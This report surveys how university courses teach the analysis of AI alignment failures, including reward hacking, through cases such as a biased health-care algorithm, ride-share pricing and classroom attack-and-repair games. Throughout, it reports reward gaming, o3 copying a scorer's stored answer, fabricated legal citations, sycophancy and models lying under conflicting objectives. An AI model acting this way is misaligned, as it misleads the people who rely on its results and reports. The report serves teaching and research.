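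The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's medical costs in the next year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but at the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients generated about $1,800 less in spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so cost was a misleading measure of how sick they were.

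Suppose, using simpler, invented figures, that a hospital spends $2,000 a year per condition on White patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $8,000, so they get the same score. If the programme admits everyone above $9,000, it admits a White patient with five conditions but not a Black patient with five. A perfect predictor of cost would make the same choices, so more accurate predictions would not help.

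The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not a corrected algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real algorithm would have to predict.

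The researchers then used the hospital's data to train three new algorithms that differed only in the outcome they predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores on each.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
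| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the predicted outcome nearly doubled the Black share. This effect was smaller than in the simulation, but a working algorithm could achieve it. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried predicting a mixture of health and cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

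The problem is partly a measurement error. The algorithm was meant to find patients with complex health needs, and cost understated need more for one group than for the other. A statistician could discover this by comparing patients' scores with their illnesses, without holding any view on racial justice. Anyone who wanted the programme to reach the sickest patients would want to correct the error.

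The correction would leave questions of justice open. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients cost less partly because poverty makes care harder to get, and partly because of distrust or bias in their dealings with doctors. A better algorithm would stop adding to that inequality but wouldn't remove its causes. The programme also can't take everyone who is ill. Counting chronic conditions gives arthritis and heart failure the same weight, and giving them different weights means judging which illness matters more. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs would also benefit most. If that assumption is wrong, someone has to decide which of the two groups to prioritise.

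Even the programme's purpose is open to dispute. The researchers call predicting cost a reasonable choice, because the programme exists partly to save money. But these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so avoidable costs would probably have been a better target even for a manager who cared only about savings. Predicting them would also have brought in more Black patients. This weakens the defence such a manager might offer, that the algorithm worked and its critics were objecting to the goal.

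### Two tests

Two questions can help separate the parts of a case like this. They are this report's own rules of thumb, and nobody has tried them out on students.

- The agreement test: if everyone affected agreed on the goal, would the problem remain? If so, there is a technical fault to find.
- The obedience test: if the system did exactly what its designers meant, would the dispute remain? If so, there is a value conflict to argue about.

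The table applies them to four cases. The costly safety measure is a second operator in each of Uber's test cars, assuming a second operator makes the cars safer.

| Case | Would the problem survive agreement? | Would the dispute survive obedience? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Yes, the boat would still circle | No, everyone wanted it to finish | Technical fault |
| Unequal false positives in the risk tool | No, if people agreed which inequality to accept | Yes, over which inequality to accept | Value conflict |
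| Health-care algorithm | Yes, cost would still pick the wrong patients | Yes, over need, benefit and savings | Both |
| Second operator in a test car | No, if people agreed how much testing to give up | Yes, over safety against faster testing | Value conflict |

The agreement test works only if the goal is specific enough for someone to check whether a system has met it. Everyone might agree that a risk tool should be fair but mean different things by "fair", so the problem would remain.

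A specific goal can still be impossible to meet. This would be the case if everyone agreed that the risk tool must treat both groups equally on all three measures in Chouldechova's identity. The problem would remain despite their agreement, so it would count as technical under the test, even though no engineer could fix it.

The obedience test is hard to apply when designers meant more than one thing. The health-care algorithm's designers may have wanted both to find the sickest patients and to save money, without noticing that these aims could favour different patients. The test can also miss a conflict that nobody knows about. Black patients who narrowly missed the programme had no way to compare their scores with those of healthier White patients, so they had nothing specific to dispute. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that there is no conflict unless the people affected can see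 what the system does.

### Ethics inside the design work

Some philosophers would object to sorting problems into moral and technical ones. *Ethics as Design* (Caroline Whitbeck, 1996) compares a person facing a moral problem with an engineer facing a design problem. Ethics teachers often ask students to judge between two given answers, but the person who has the problem must think of a response, usually with incomplete information and several requirements to satisfy at once. There may be no single best response, but some are better than others and some are plainly wrong.

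Whitbeck would therefore treat the health-care case as a design problem with moral requirements. The designers need an outcome that identifies sick people, that they can calculate from the data they have, and that doesn't disadvantage one group. Predicting a mixture of health and cost is one attempt, but it leaves 7,758 excess conditions, which is a reason to try another. Her view fits Harvard's ethical specifications well. It helps less when the right answer is to build nothing, unless students remember that they may reject the assignment.

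Louise Bezuidenhout and Emanuele Ratti, in *What does it mean to embed ethics in data science?* (2021), argue that ethics teaching should attend to the small choices data scientists make in their daily work, which they call microethics, and to the character traits that help people make those choices well. The decision to predict total medical spending is a good example, since it may have seemed like just a choice of which column in the claims data to use.

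Good character might not have been enough to catch the mistake, however. Obermeyer and colleagues report that an evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind also measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A conscientious data scientist could have followed that practice and seen accurate predictions for both groups. Someone had to think of comparing how ill patients in each group were at the same score, and then obtain the medical records to do it.

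## Have ethics modules taught reward hacking, and how?

Reward hacking has been taught at least at Stanford, where a 2023 lecture for the introductory AI course explained it and gave examples. But students seem to have had little practice working with the idea. In the published materials of four modules from Harvard and Stanford, lecturers explain failures and students discuss goals, but no exercise asks students to repair a faulty reward and test the repair. Two classroom games, one in Barcelona and one in a Stanford course on moral agency, come closer to this kind of exercise.

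### A fair price for a ride

In *CS 184*, Donohue (2022) describes a module she wrote for Harvard's undergraduate course on reinforcement learning. Her first goal was for students to recognise the importance of "a good / correct reward function". She also wanted them to see that choosing a reward always involves values, and to explain why different rewards benefit different groups. Students read excerpts from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that economic inequalities are unjust unless they benefit the least well off. They also read news stories about wheelchair access to Uber's cars and about higher fares in non-white areas. In class, they discussed an imaginary ride-share app that uses reinforcement learning to set prices, then applied Rawls's principle to those prices.

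For homework, students wrote five to seven sentences on one thing that a just utility function for the app should or should not include. They had to say whether including it favours the least well off, and whether those people would do better under a different function. The last question comes close to failure analysis, because students had to predict what the app would do under each function. But they could ignore competitors' prices and shareholders' demands, and they didn't have to work out which prices would score highest, so in practice a "correct" reward function meant a just one.

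A reward based on a just aim can still fail, as the ride-share case could have shown. Suppose the designers accept Rawls's priority for the worst off, so they reward the app for a shorter average wait among people who book rides in whichever district waits longest. In this invented example, 100 people in a poor outlying district want a ride each evening, and the district has the city's longest wait under either of two pricing policies. The first policy draws drivers there, so 90 people ride after nine minutes and ten give up. The second sets fares so high that only 20 people book, and they wait five minutes. The second policy earns the higher reward, although far fewer people get rides.

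| How the designers measure the district's average wait | Policy that draws drivers in | Policy that prices people out |
|---|---|---|
| People who book | 9 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Everyone who opens the app, with 30 minutes for each person who gives up | 11.1 minutes | 25 minutes |
| The same measure, after 78 of the 80 people priced out stop opening the app | 11.1 minutes | 7.3 minutes |

The first measure rewards the app for excluding the people the designers wanted to help. Counting those who give up fixes this at first, but over a longer run most of them stop opening the app and disappear from the data. Students could find this with a few minutes of arithmetic, but they would still need something like Rawls's argument to explain why the designers should give that district priority.

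Donohue found that the conversation became too abstract unless students knew the program's state, which is what it can observe, and the actions available to it. Students need the same details to work out how a program could game its reward, so her case was already close to being a technical exercise.

### Two Stanford lectures on failure

Stanford's introductory AI course, CS 221, taught reward hacking directly in autumn 2023. In slides for a video lecture, Caldwell and colleagues pair it with negative side effects, which occur when a system disturbs its surroundings while pursuing its goal, as when a robot splashes pedestrians as it rolls past. Students were supposed to learn to identify both problems and evaluate how they arise. The examples of misalignment include the robot that moved the table; Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced racist and sexist tweets; the health-care algorithm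 that used cost as a measure of need; and Facebook's attempt in 2021 to promote official posts in favour of vaccines, which ended up making misinformation visible. The slides list general causes, such as an objective that covers only some aspects of the environment, but include no fixes or exercises.

Some of the examples are hard to diagnose from the slides alone. Caldwell and colleagues classify ChatGPT's invention of legal cases, which a lawyer then submitted to a court, as reward hacking. To check this, a student would have to know what ChatGPT's training had rewarded. The diagnosis may be right if human raters had preferred complete, confident answers to ones that admitted gaps, but the system may instead have been producing plausible text about something it didn't know, without exploiting its reward. The slides also list an AI system displacing every worker in an industry as a side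 effect. But its owners may have bought it for that purpose, in which case the dispute is about their goal.

The spring 2024 lecture for the same course goes further because Deng and Rivera spend most of it on repairs. After the boat race, they explain that designers' intentions are hard to specify, partly because people leave so much unsaid, such as that the system shouldn't break the law. They then introduce constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps safety requirements separate from the reward. The designers define a cost for unsafe behaviour and set a limit on it, and training looks for the policy with the highest return that stays within the limit:

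maximise *J*(π) subject to *J*<sub>c</sub>(π) ≤ *d*.

Here *J*(π) is again the return, *J*<sub>c</sub>(π) is the expected cost and *d* is the limit.

This partly answers Gabriel's worry about keeping a score-maximising system within people's rights. If each of the delivery robot's garden crossings counts as 1 towards a limit of zero, the robot may never cross, however valuable the shortcut. If the limit is an average of 0.01 crossings per delivery, the robot may cross on one delivery in a hundred, and it scores highest by using that crossing for the most valuable shortcut. The formula doesn't determine which limit the designers should choose.

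Deng and Rivera warn that a system can also hack its constraints, because they may not cover every unsafe condition. A robot whose map leaves out a new garden, for example, could drive across it without breaking any rule. The lecture's other repair is to learn a reward from human feedback. This can capture requirements that are hard to write down, but the feedback varies in quality and the constraints the system learns from it stay hidden. Deng and Rivera also want designers to consider who gives the feedback, whether those people are paid fairly and what biases they may introduce. They cite a *Time* report that OpenAI used Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. The lecture therefore raises questions of justice, but it treats the original fault as technical rather than as a value conflict. Its slides don't give students a faulty system to repair.

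### Moral "reward hacking"

The ethics lectures in CS 234, Stanford's reinforcement learning course, are mainly about what an aligned system should aim at. Stanford's Embedded Ethics programme lists them as two 45-minute lectures. Dan Webber developed the original materials, and Wanheng Hu taught a version in winter 2026. The first lecture compared a user's intentions, preferences and best interests. Its case studies were AI agents and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user.

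The second lecture in Hu (2026), *Value Alignment*, considers how AI agents affect people other than their owners. Students imagine that many people have agents that monitor the market and buy concert tickets at the best price. Each agent may do what its owner wants, but together they may cause price spikes and give some users an unfair advantage. The class then considers two ways to align systems with morality. A "top-down" designer writes moral principles into the system, for example through its reward function. A "bottom-up" designer has the system learn from examples or human feedback, and must decide whose examples to use.

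In the top-down part, Hu uses moral "reward hacking" to mean cases where following badly specified moral principles would lead an agent to behave badly in surprising ways. He asks students how an agent told to maximise everyone's total happiness might surprise us. A student could answer that it might drug people into contentment. To reach that answer, the student has to find the behaviour that scores highest under a stated objective, which is the third step of failure analysis.

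The comparison with ordinary reward hacking has a limit. Everyone agrees that the boat should have finished the race, so they can check whether a new reward works. A committed utilitarian, however, might accept a conclusion that shocks the rest of the class and argue that their classmates' intuitions are wrong. Students can still test a moral principle against cases, as philosophers often do, but when a principle conflicts with their judgement about a case, they have to decide which to revise, and they can't settle that by running the system again.

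Some of Hu's other material is closer to engineering because it briefly describes both the cause of a failure and a fix. A self-driving car that learns from human drivers may never see how to respond to a deadly brake failure. Hu lists this as a technical problem and recommends training on as many rare cases as designers can imagine.

An earlier version of the lectures may have included more on reward hacking. Recall's *Stanford CS234 Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an automatic summary of a recorded class that may contain errors, describes Webber discussing an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. In the extreme version, it turns the whole Earth into paperclips, and in milder versions it schedules excessive shifts for workers or makes poor-quality paperclips. Adding a quality requirement, or telling it to maximise long-term profit, could still leave the workers badly treated. If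 the summary is accurate, Webber showed students how one fix after another can fail. The class spent longer discussing whether a news chatbot should follow its users' preferences or their best interests. Those who favoured preferences worried about paternalism, and those who favoured best interests worried about echo chambers.

### What the four modules asked of students

The table compares the modules by the seven steps of failure analysis, from stating the intent to testing the repair. A step counts even if only the lecturer carried it out.

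| | Donohue, CS 184, 2022 | Caldwell and colleagues, CS 221, 2023 | Deng and Rivera, CS 221, 2024 | Hu, CS 234, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's training | Probably philosophy, as is usual in Harvard's programme | Slides give no field | Slides give no field | Hu has a doctorate, but the slides give no field; Webber has a philosophy doctorate and a computer science degree |
| Definition of the problem | A reward may neglect the least well off | A system may game its reward or cause side effects | A system may not conform to its designers' goals | A system may serve the wrong target, including its user at others' expense |
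| Main examples | Ride-share prices | Table-moving robot, invented legal cases | Boat race | Ticket-buying agents, happiness-maximising agent |
| Students' work | Group discussion and one paragraph of homework | No exercise on the slides | No exercise on the slides | Class discussion |
| Steps of failure analysis | Debating the intent, and predicting who would benefit | Stating the intent, comparing it with behaviour, listing general causes | Most steps up to repair, with warnings about how repairs fail | Debating the intent, looking for high-scoring behaviour, outlining some repairs |

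None of these materials includes an exercise in which students find a fault, repair it and check the repair. This is modest evidence about ethics teaching generally, because it comes from four modules at two universities that happened to publish their materials. Slides are also a poor record of a class. Deng may have asked students to fix the boat's reward, and Caldwell's video may have come with homework. Donohue's write-up is more reliable because she describes the activities and reproduces the assignment.

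### Attack and repair as a game

A game from Barcelona is built around the missing steps. Mediavilla Southwood, Pons Echevarria and colleagues ran it with data science students at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC). They were undergraduates themselves, nine in data science at UPC and three in philosophy at the Universitat de Barcelona. In their article they don't name a teacher or course, or say who devised the game, so the game is an example of students teaching students rather than of a philosophy-led module.

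One side played a domestic robot that had to clean dishes, and the other played its developers. On each turn, the robot's side proposed a way to earn the reward without doing the job properly, and the developers changed the reward function to prevent it. Most hacks hid the dirt from the robot's sensors by stacking the dishes, turning them over or painting over the dirt. If the reward counted each dish cleaned, the robot could keep earning points by dirtying more dishes and cleaning them. Rewarding the number of clean dishes at the end of the evening would remove that incentive, but the robot could still earn the reward by hiding dirt.

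The game covers most of failure analysis without equipment or programming. Each new attack also tests the latest repair, though it is not a very strong test. Mediavilla Southwood and colleagues ran the game with six groups and report few unique ideas, with many proposals repeated across groups. A reward that survives a few turns against other students has therefore been tested only against hacks that people readily think of. Reinforcement learning can find others, such as moving the table. The article includes many of the attacks but none of the revised reward functions, and the researchers didn't measure what the players learned.

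In *Alignment*, Jared Moore and David Gottlieb use a similar contest to teach moral philosophy. A "red team" looks for a harmful way to satisfy a moral principle exactly as written. A "blue team" then refines the principle to make it harder to abuse while keeping its original intent. The three principles are to maximise the wellbeing of all sentient beings, to make the worst-off as well off as possible, and to bring about the world that most people most want.

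The second principle is close to the one Donohue's students applied to fares. A red team might propose painlessly killing the worst-off people, which raises the lowest level of wellbeing among those who remain. The blue team could respond by counting anyone killed as having the lowest possible wellbeing. The red team might then spend everyone else's wealth on a barely noticeable improvement for one person, and the blue team would have to decide whether this is a loophole or what the principle requires. Students may disagree about whether anything has gone wrong in this case, whereas a painted-over dish in the dishwashing game is plainly still dirty.

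This exercise doesn't come from an embedded module either. *How to make a moral agent* (Moore and Gottlieb, 2026) describes a full course that Stanford lists under both computer science and philosophy, with two 80-minute meetings a week. Still, the game needs little preparation and would fit into a single class. It also shows that looking for loopholes and closing them can be part of a philosophy lesson.

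Some of Stanford's other ethics assignments already use students' own technical work. In one for the AI course, students use a decision model they have built to represent a coastal city preparing for rising seas, according to Stanford Embedded Ethics. They run it over 40 years and over 100, and vary how heavily it discounts the wellbeing of future people. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 61% of its weight, but at 5% it keeps only about 8%. Students see that looking further ahead, or discounting less, makes the model invest more now, and then assess their choices against five ethical positions on future generations. They change an objective and watch the behaviour change, as they would when testing a repair, although nothing in this model is broken.

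Another assignment in that course deals with a real fault in programs that flag toxic comments. They often flag harmless comments that mention a demographic group, because many toxic comments attack such groups and the programs learn to associate the mention with toxicity. The assignment's title refers to "maximum group loss", the average error for the group on which the program performs worst. Reducing that error is a statistical counterpart of Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off, so a class could discuss Rawls and debug a program in the same exercise.

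### Why the modules differ

The teachers' training may explain part of the pattern. The two modules that concentrate on what a system should aim at are Donohue's, which a philosopher probably wrote, and one based on Webber's materials. But both belong to reinforcement learning courses, while both lectures that concentrate on failure belong to a general AI course. Four modules are too few to separate the effect of the teacher from that of the course.

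Other evidence suggests that an instructor's training isn't decisive. Dabhi and Goel's *Ethics Module* (2021) is an ethics class on reinforcement learning for robots, written at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. Its listed activities are online posts and a discussion assignment, so people based in a robotics department also chose discussion. Webber studied computer science and had worked in software development, but his lectures are mostly about values. At Harvard, Pope built a philosopher-led class around the Cruise accident.

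Lack of time probably explains why the modules left out repair and testing better than it explains their choice of subject. Harvard's ethics class had a single 75-minute slot, and Donohue's students were so eager to talk that she recommends ending the discussion sooner to leave time for applying the philosophy. Training and retraining a program in the same class would have been difficult. But the CS 234 lectures had 90 minutes in total, enough for a round of the dishwashing game.

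The material already taught in the host course may matter more. *CS/Stat 184*, Harvard's course page for 2022, lists 20 lectures before the ethics class. The lectures were mathematical, and all the homework included programming, using a standard set of simulated environments. These students were unusually well prepared to investigate a bad reward, and Donohue may have assumed that they needed a philosopher less for that than for an introduction to justice. Yet none of the 20 lecture titles mentions designing or misspecifying a reward, so possibly neither teacher covered the subject, though a lecturer could have done so under another title.

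Technical courses can teach reward hacking themselves. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, introduces it through King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. The University of Colorado Boulder's *CSCA 5922* has a nearly two-hour module on designing rewards and checking that they match the intended behaviour. An ethics teacher whose students had just taken such a class could reasonably spend the whole session on what a system should aim at.

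Donohue writes that applications of reinforcement learning were "few and far between" in 2022, so she imagined an app that didn't yet exist. That shortage doesn't explain why the class left out reward hacking, since the boat race dated from 2016 and Krakovna and colleagues had published their account of specification gaming in 2020. But those cases came from games and simulations, so they would have been little use in a lesson about who is harmed by a product.

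The shortage didn't last. Harvard's course pages *CS/Stat 184* (2023) and *CS/Stat 184(0): Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) add health care and education to the list of applications. Both schedule another ethics class but don't show whether it kept the ride-share case. By winter 2026, METR had documented o3 copying a scorer's stored answer. Hu could have used that or many similar cases, but he used imaginary ticket agents. The previous lecture had used sycophancy to show that a user's preferences and best interests can differ. Sycophancy could also have served as a case of reward hacking, because if users rate flattering answers highly, training on their ratings will reward flattery. Students could try to design a rating that doesn't reward it.

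Stanford's computer systems course is a useful comparison because its ethics materials include famous engineering failures. According to Stanford Embedded Ethics, students complete a programming problem on saturating arithmetic, which holds a number at its maximum instead of letting it overflow. They then study the failed launch of the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of what overflow can cause. Later they discuss the Therac-25, a medical device that gave patients lethal doses of radiation because of a timing error in its software. The ethics teachers could rely on the course to teach these kinds of faults, and students had already programmed a way to prevent overflow before they studied the Ariane failure.

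## Who would need to teach the analysis of alignment failures?

People have argued for decades about whether philosophers or computer scientists should teach computer ethics. Deborah Johnson, who wrote one of the first textbooks on the subject, asked this in the title of a 1994 article, "Who Should Teach Computer Ethics and Computers & Society?" Kopec and colleagues cite it for the worry that computer scientists who don't specialise in ethics may lack the training or experience to teach it alone. *From Awareness to Action* replies to a letter from computer scientists who wanted to leave ethics to philosophers and sociologists, and who thought it "hard to imagine a computer scientist" running a role-play or a laboratory session on ranking patients for organ transplants.

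Tavani (2002) described the debate as ongoing in *Applying an interdisciplinary approach to teaching computer ethics*. Johnson returned to it around the time she retired, in *What is the relationship between computer technology and ethical issues?* She argues that computer technologies and social arrangements shape each other, and that ethical analysis is about those arrangements and the values in them. On that view, someone who teaches the subject needs to know a good deal about both the technologies and the social arrangements.

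A philosopher teaching failure analysis may not know enough engineering to check a student's diagnosis. A university could train a philosopher, have its machine learning staff teach the analysis, pair two teachers or appoint one person to both departments. Examples of all four exist, but most are ethics modules or whole courses on alignment, and none is a short module on failure analysis.

### A philosopher with technical preparation

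A philosopher who already teaches an embedded module has class time and knows how to run a discussion, so the simplest plan may be to teach that person some machine learning. *Embedded EthiCS* reports that a teaching assistant at Harvard spends 14 to 20 hours a week preparing and teaching three or four modules. Over a 13-week term, that comes to between about 45 and 87 hours a module, while the computer scientist in charge of the course typically contributes three. Grosz and colleagues recommend choosing the topic before term starts, so that the philosopher has time to learn the technical side. They say philosophers need financial as well as intellectual support for this.

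Forty-five hours should be enough for the philosopher to master one small case, such as the boat race, and plan the class. Preparing for students' unexpected fixes is harder, because the philosopher has to judge on the spot whether they would work.

Angelou, a philosopher with some of this preparation, describes in *Teaching* an AI safety course she designed and taught at Queens College in New York from autumn 2023 to spring 2025. She posted her first syllabus as *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, and writes that it reflects her training in philosophy, AI safety and the social study of science and technology. Her students needed no background in AI, so the first three weeks explained how it works, including neural networks. Later weeks covered superintelligence, consciousness and what we owe to future people.

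Technical alignment came in week 14 of 15. The only reading was the 2016 survey by Amodei and colleagues, which lists reward hacking among its problems. Two earlier weeks, on learning values and pursuing goals, had prepared students for it. The order makes sense for a course on how AI could affect humanity's future. It also suggests that a philosopher with technical preparation won't necessarily spend much time on diagnosis, though one syllabus is slim evidence. By spring 2025, the course was online with no fixed meeting times (Angelou, 2025, *Phil 122, Queens College, City University of New York, Spring 2025*). Weekly self-reviews counted for 20% of the grade, and a mid-term and a final for 40% each.

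*Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety* is a post by a teacher about to give an AI safety course for the fourth time. It warns that students may:

- conclude that alignment is hopeless
- miss the history behind the problem
- get more excited about what AI can do than about making it safe
- object that sexist and racist algorithms matter more
- finish the course with nothing to do next

The advice on the fourth point is to present discriminatory algorithms as misalignment that is already happening, and the health-care algorithm fits this well. The writer had met few of these problems in class and was mostly trying to anticipate them. None of the five is about a student who misdiagnoses a failure, or a teacher who can't tell that the diagnosis is wrong. That may seldom matter in a course that is mostly reading and argument, but it would come up every week in failure analysis.

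### A machine learning instructor

A machine learning instructor is much better placed to catch a wrong diagnosis. In CS 690S, the alignment course he teaches at UMass Amherst, Scott Niekum scheduled the class on reward hacking two days after one on reinforcement learning. His students submit code and a short report for each programming assignment, so they have to find out whether their own systems work.

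Boaz Barak's graduate course at Harvard goes further towards testing ideas in class. In *CS 2881R*, Barak (2025) planned for a group of students to present a small experiment at most of the 13 meetings. For the October class on scheming, reward hacking and deception, the experiment was to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead a model to lie. Barak writes in his mid-course post *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he had feared the groups would have too little time to do anything, but that the experiments were going well. He found it useful to hear about failed attempts, since researchers usually present only the finished product. However, only one group carries out each week's experiment, and the other students watch.

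Many computer science teachers are uncomfortable raising moral issues in class. Quinn (2006), in *On Teaching Computer Ethics within a Computer Science Department*, reports this reluctance among many of his colleagues, and Grosz and colleagues met it at Harvard. Most departments taught ethics themselves anyway. Quinn polled 50 accredited American departments in 2005 and found that 55% required an ethics course taught within computer science, 30% covered ethics in their ordinary courses, and 15% sent students to another department, usually philosophy. However, several departments had created their own course mainly to satisfy accreditors, so the poll is weak evidence of how willing the teachers were.

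The reluctance may also matter less for failure analysis, because computer scientists routinely work out why programs misbehave. The greater danger is that the class never discusses whether the objective was good. Niekum's course has sessions on learning a reward from people's behaviour and on modelling their preferences. None of the session titles mentions whose preferences should count, although that question could easily come up in a class on AI risks.

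Barak does ask such questions. His schedule includes the economic effects of AI, surveillance and military uses, and his students wrote their own specifications for how a model should behave. But he worries that students learn less when the class becomes "too philosophical" and they get too little practice. The specification exercise ran so long that he had to move that week's experiment to the next class, even though his classes last two hours and 45 minutes. A teacher who tried both in an ordinary class would have less than half that time.

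Another difficulty is that Barak also works for OpenAI, and ties like this will be common among experts on alignment. He discloses his job to students and invites them to complain to him or to Harvard if it troubles them. He also tries to find speakers from elsewhere, but he admits in his post that it is easier for him to get them from OpenAI. Four of the ten guests named in his schedule worked there. The two guests for the class on reward hacking came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which is a sensible choice because the class may discuss misbehavior by OpenAI's own models.

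Quinn gives a good reason for technical staff to teach some ethics despite these difficulties. Students who learn mathematics from mathematicians still see their computer science professors use it, but if only philosophers teach ethics, students may never see a computer science professor "doing ethics" and may decide that it is somebody else's job. A machine learning lecturer who asks whether a reward function serves the right people shows students that engineers ask this too.

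### Two teachers

Two teachers can divide the work so that neither has to learn the other's field thoroughly. Bernardo Zacka, a political scientist, and Bailey Flanigan, who has appointments in political science and computing, teach MIT's undergraduate course *C42 AI Alignment*. Students need no particular preparation, though basic algorithms and probability help. They do problem sets and short response papers, and then a research project. Neither teacher is listed as a philosopher, but Johnson notes that universities often use "ethicist" for people from many fields in the humanities and social sciences.

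One of the subject's topics is how well technical methods of asking people about their values capture their considered judgements, which is a question about a proxy objective. Suppose a city asks residents to choose quickly between pairs of bus timetables and trains a planner on their answers. The answers stand in for what residents would think after learning who depends on each route, and a planner could score well on them while cutting a route that most residents would have kept on reflection. Students need statistics to measure the gap between the quick answers and the considered judgements, and political theory to explain why the considered judgements should count for more. MIT doesn't list reward hacking by name among the topics.

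Team teaching takes two people's time, and having two teachers doesn't guarantee a joint lesson. According to Quinn's poll, the computer science and philosophy departments at the University of Alabama in Huntsville took turns teaching the ethics course, so a student presumably had a teacher from only one of them. The syllabus for the team-taught course *AI in Context* (Cao, Haas and colleagues, 2024, in *PHIL GR9180 Approaches to Applied Ethics*) has four sessions on philosophical questions, including one on alignment, and others on the history of AI and its role in music and writing.

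Goetze's *Integrating Ethics into Computer Science Education* distinguishes three ways of combining fields in teaching. In multidisciplinary teaching, each field works on the problem separately and hands over its results. In interdisciplinary teaching, people from both fields work on the same project with their own methods, and each stage informs the next. In transdisciplinary teaching, they also share a set of concepts and may create a new field, as happened with cognitive science. A multidisciplinary course might explain the robot arm's fault on Monday and discuss responsibility on Wednesday. In an interdisciplinary class, a philosopher might object that the new reward still ignores the person standing next to the table, and the engineer would have to rewrite it.

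Goetze argues that computer ethics should be at least interdisciplinary, because students otherwise learn to treat ethics as an extra. Failure analysis gives a more practical reason. Unless the person who states what a system is for also sees the proposed repair, nobody will check the repair against that purpose. In *Considerations for Improving Comprehensive Undergraduate Computing Ethics Education*, Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) found that most of their respondents wanted a multidisciplinary team to teach computing ethics. This finding is about preferences and doesn't show what students would learn from such a team.

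### A joint appointment

In Quinn's 2005 poll, Northeastern University was among the few institutions that sent computer science students to another department for ethics. By autumn 2021 it had created two permanent teaching posts shared between philosophy and computer science. Kopec and colleagues report that the holders, Meica Magnani and Vance Ricks, ran modules in seven sections of five courses that term. Developing and teaching the modules took the equivalent of one course from each person's teaching load.

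Permanent staff can improve a module each year and get to know the lecturers whose classes they visit. A doctoral student who learns enough about reinforcement learning to teach one case will probably graduate soon afterwards, and someone else will have to learn it from scratch. Kopec and colleagues also present the arrangement as a cheaper alternative to Harvard's, since Northeastern had no philosophy doctoral programme and the new model needed no postdoctoral fellows.

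Someone with a joint title may not be able to debug a trained system. A department would have to decide whether it wants someone who can discuss machine learning or someone who can do it, and should expect few applicants of the second kind. Johnson says that no programmes train people specifically to teach and research computer ethics. Quinn adds that computer scientists will put more effort into learning to teach ethics if it counts towards their salaries, promotion and tenure, and the same is surely true of a philosopher who spends a year learning reinforcement learning.

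### Does a computer scientist have to take part?

Grosz and colleagues call it "crucial" for the course lecturer to participate fully in designing the ethics module and to be personally involved in the class. Kopec and colleagues, however, conclude that a programme can succeed largely without the lecturers' help, though they think more of it would be useful. In 2021, partly because of the pandemic, they built and ran some modules with minimal consultation with the lecturers.

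The evidence on both sides is weaker than the wording suggests. Harvard's claim comes from its staff's experience, and its pilot didn't compare modules with and without an involved lecturer. Northeastern didn't make this comparison either, though lecturers' involvement varied a lot from course to course. Some of Northeastern's modules were also revisions of earlier ones that computer scientists had worked on extensively, so a philosopher teaching one of these without a computer scientist present was still using a computer scientist's work.

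Harvard and Northeastern also mean different things by success. Harvard has the lecturer attend partly so that students see the lecturer takes ethics seriously. Northeastern's evidence of success was its survey of students' attitudes and opinions.

So Northeastern's result probably doesn't apply to failure analysis. Students can come to believe that technology design is full of value choices even if their teacher gets a technical detail wrong, but in failure analysis that mistake would teach them the wrong diagnosis. If a teacher blamed the Tempe accident mainly on the braking delay, students would learn a mistaken account and could still report high confidence in a survey.

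Northeastern's experience suggests a compromise. A computer scientist could do most of the work once, by choosing a case, checking the explanation and preparing answers to likely questions. A philosopher could then teach from the computer scientist's notes for several years. This should work for questions the computer scientist expected, so its value depends on how often students ask other questions.

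### Seven weeks on failures, with no programming

A graduate course at a science and engineering university in Japan tried to teach some of these skills to students with very different backgrounds. It was open to exchange students and met for three and a half hours a week over seven weeks. Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), who describe the course in *Beyond Prompting*, divided the 35 students into seven groups. The course began with machine learning and generative models, moved on to alignment, and included three invited talks.

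Tan and colleagues separate AI safety education from AI ethics, which they say focuses on values, norms and effects on society. They define safety education as learning to recognise common failures, plan simple evaluations that would detect them and propose practical remedies. This is close to the failure framing, and they adopted it partly because Japanese courses mostly taught ethics and general literacy. For the midterm, each group chose one failure, such as a badly specified reward, and presented the risk, ways to test for it and one or two remedies. For the final project, groups wrote a longer plan in which they also had to identify who might be harmed and what would count as success.

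The course included no programming, so students planned tests without running them. That makes it accessible to people who can't code, and planning a good test is a skill. But students who only propose a remedy on paper don't find out whether it works. Several students seem to have wanted programming, and one asked for "more technical with actual coding". Tan and colleagues plan to add instructor-run demonstrations of five to eight minutes, which would show students a failure without requiring them to write code.

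Nineteen of the 35 students completed a voluntary, anonymous survey at the end. On each of three questions about learning goals, 16 said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal and two said they had not achieved it at all. Depending on how the 16 students who did not respond would have answered, the favourable share of all 35 could be anywhere from 46% to 91%.

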